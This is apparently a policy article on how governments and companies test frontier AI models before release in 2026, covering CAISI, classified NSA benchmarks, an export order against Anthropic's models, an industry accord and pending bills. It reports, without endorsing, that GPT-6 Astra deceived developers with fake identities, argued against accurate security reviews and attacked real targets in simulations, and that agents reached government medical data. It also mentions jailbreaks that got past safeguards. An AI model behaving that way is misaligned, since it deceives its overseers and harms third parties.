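In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models before release under voluntary agreements. By spring 2026 it had agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic and had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch* reports that developers often supply versions with fewer safeguards or none. Capability tests need this kind of access.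 But CAISI has no permanent legal standing, and a bad result doesn't oblige a developer to do anything.

On June 2, President Trump added a second process with an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which provides for a government review of up to 30 days before a release. The National Security Agency runs the benchmarks and keeps them classified, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* notes that the order rules out any mandatory licence or approval, though some officials had earlier compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves medicines.

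The detailed rules are secret too. The White House finalised them in August but hadn't published them by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The government may have a named test and a passing score, but the public can't check either.

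Britain's AISI does publish results, though not always in time to affect a launch. Its report on unsanctioned attacks by GPT-6 Astra came out 25 days after the model went on sale. In simulations, the model created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. It often seemed to know it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets it had said were real. These details come from *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026). OpenAI kept selling the model, and no rule required it to respond.

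METR has had deeper access to Anthropic's internal data, but Anthropic decided how much of the evidence readers could see.

### The one time a government stopped a model

In June 2026 the US government forced a leading model off the market. Anthropic had just launched Claude Fable 5 for the public and the less restricted Mythos 5 for selected customers. On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to either model. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone that night, according to Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026). Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the order an unprecedented use of export controls.

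The government said that a trusted partner had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards that unlocked the abilities of Mythos. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that CNN learned the partner was Amazon. Anthropic replied that the jailbreaks were simple and that similar ones worked on other companies' public models.

About two weeks later, the government let around 100 US organisations use Mythos 5 again. On June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks", according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026).

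This was a stronger consequence than any published threshold had produced, but it came without a published test or passing score. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the government didn't publish the order either. Four months earlier, OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex with known universal jailbreaks, and no authority intervened. Fable 5 was more capable, so the government may have had good reason to treat it differently, but nobody outside the government can tell how serious a jailbreak has to be before it intervenes.

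A published standard would also help show that the government was treating companies equally. In March the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons. The June order may have been unrelated to that dispute, but Anthropic's customers had no published standard to check the order against.

Anthropic said the government should be able to "block unsafe deployments as part of a statutory process" that is transparent and based on technical facts, according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026).

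After OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, Sam Altman called extensive safety testing "not a bad idea" but said he didn't like "the government picking the customers", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

### Who should have decided on GPT-6.1 Astra?

When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in September, Jackson argued in Transformer, a publication about AI policy, that the company was probably right but shouldn't have been the one to decide. OpenAI makes money by having the best model on sale, and some users said they would switch to Anthropic because of the cancellation. He also doubted OpenAI's openness, because the company apparently took weeks to tell officials that its agents had got into Australian government medical data. And even if OpenAI stays careful, companies that are behind have strong reasons to take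 more risk.

The White House took the opposite approach. The day after the cancellation, it signed a one-page accord with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. The companies promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by an independent board committee. Trump called this "self-policing".

Company judgement has an advantage here. A regulator that could only apply the published capability thresholds would have had to allow the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, because none of them covered the model's faults.

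The people in this dispute disagree about whether a company should be able to approve a release alone. None of them wants to make OpenAI sell a model it would rather withhold. A government could set a legal minimum and leave companies free to be stricter, which would keep the benefit of their judgement and limit the damage when it is poor.

Newman, Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley had called for such a minimum a year earlier, in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (2025). They argued that governments, academics and civil society should help to set thresholds as well as check them, and pointed out that food and drug makers can't be the only judges of their own products' safety. In the survey for *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), 62% to 87% of experts, depending on the type of risk, agreed that independent audits before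 release would be effective.

### Plans for a shared threshold

Under the accord, the companies now have until December 31, 2026, to hire outside auditors and until January 31, 2027, to have minimum standards for their internal controls, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The auditors will assess whether the controls work properly. This is a narrower question than whether a model is safe enough to release, because a filter can work as designed and still let too much through.

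The six companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a standards body of their own. Such a group could agree on a common test faster than a legislature could. But Newman and colleagues doubt that industry initiatives count as independent when nearly all their funding comes from the leading developers. Joint standards could also lead to antitrust claims, and plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development.

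Congress has three main bills that would go further, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would create a federal regulator that could block dangerous models:

- The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies, and would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.
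- The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, so the regulator would have the power to block a model but no fixed line in law.

None of them had become law by December 4.

### Would a common test stay useful?

A shared threshold would make companies' results comparable, but tests go out of date quickly, as ExploitBench did once GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. If a law named a specific test, the test might be out of date before the law took effect.

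Companies can also train for a test they know. Keeping the questions secret, as the National Security Agency does, makes that harder, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the test is any good. An independent body could publish the method, the passing score and the consequence of failing, and keep the questions secret until it has replaced them.

The body could keep the standard constant by giving the old and new tests to the same group of models. Suppose the old capability threshold was 60%, and models that score about 60% on the old test score about 35% on the new one. The new threshold would then be 35%. Exam boards use similar methods to keep grades comparable from year to year.

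This goes wrong if the models were trained on the old questions. Suppose a model refuses 99% of the requests in an old safety test because it was trained on them, but only 95% of new ones. Matching the two scores would lower the required refusal rate from 99% to 95% without anyone deciding to relax it. To avoid this, the body would need models that had not been trained on the old test, and developers would have to let it check their training data.

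A common minimum could also become the level that every company aims for. A company that now holds back a model on its own judgement might find that decision harder to defend to investors once the model has officially passed. The EU's code reduces this problem by requiring each company to justify its own decision as well. Inspecting these justifications takes more work than checking a single score, and the Commission's evaluation unit has 36 people to do it.
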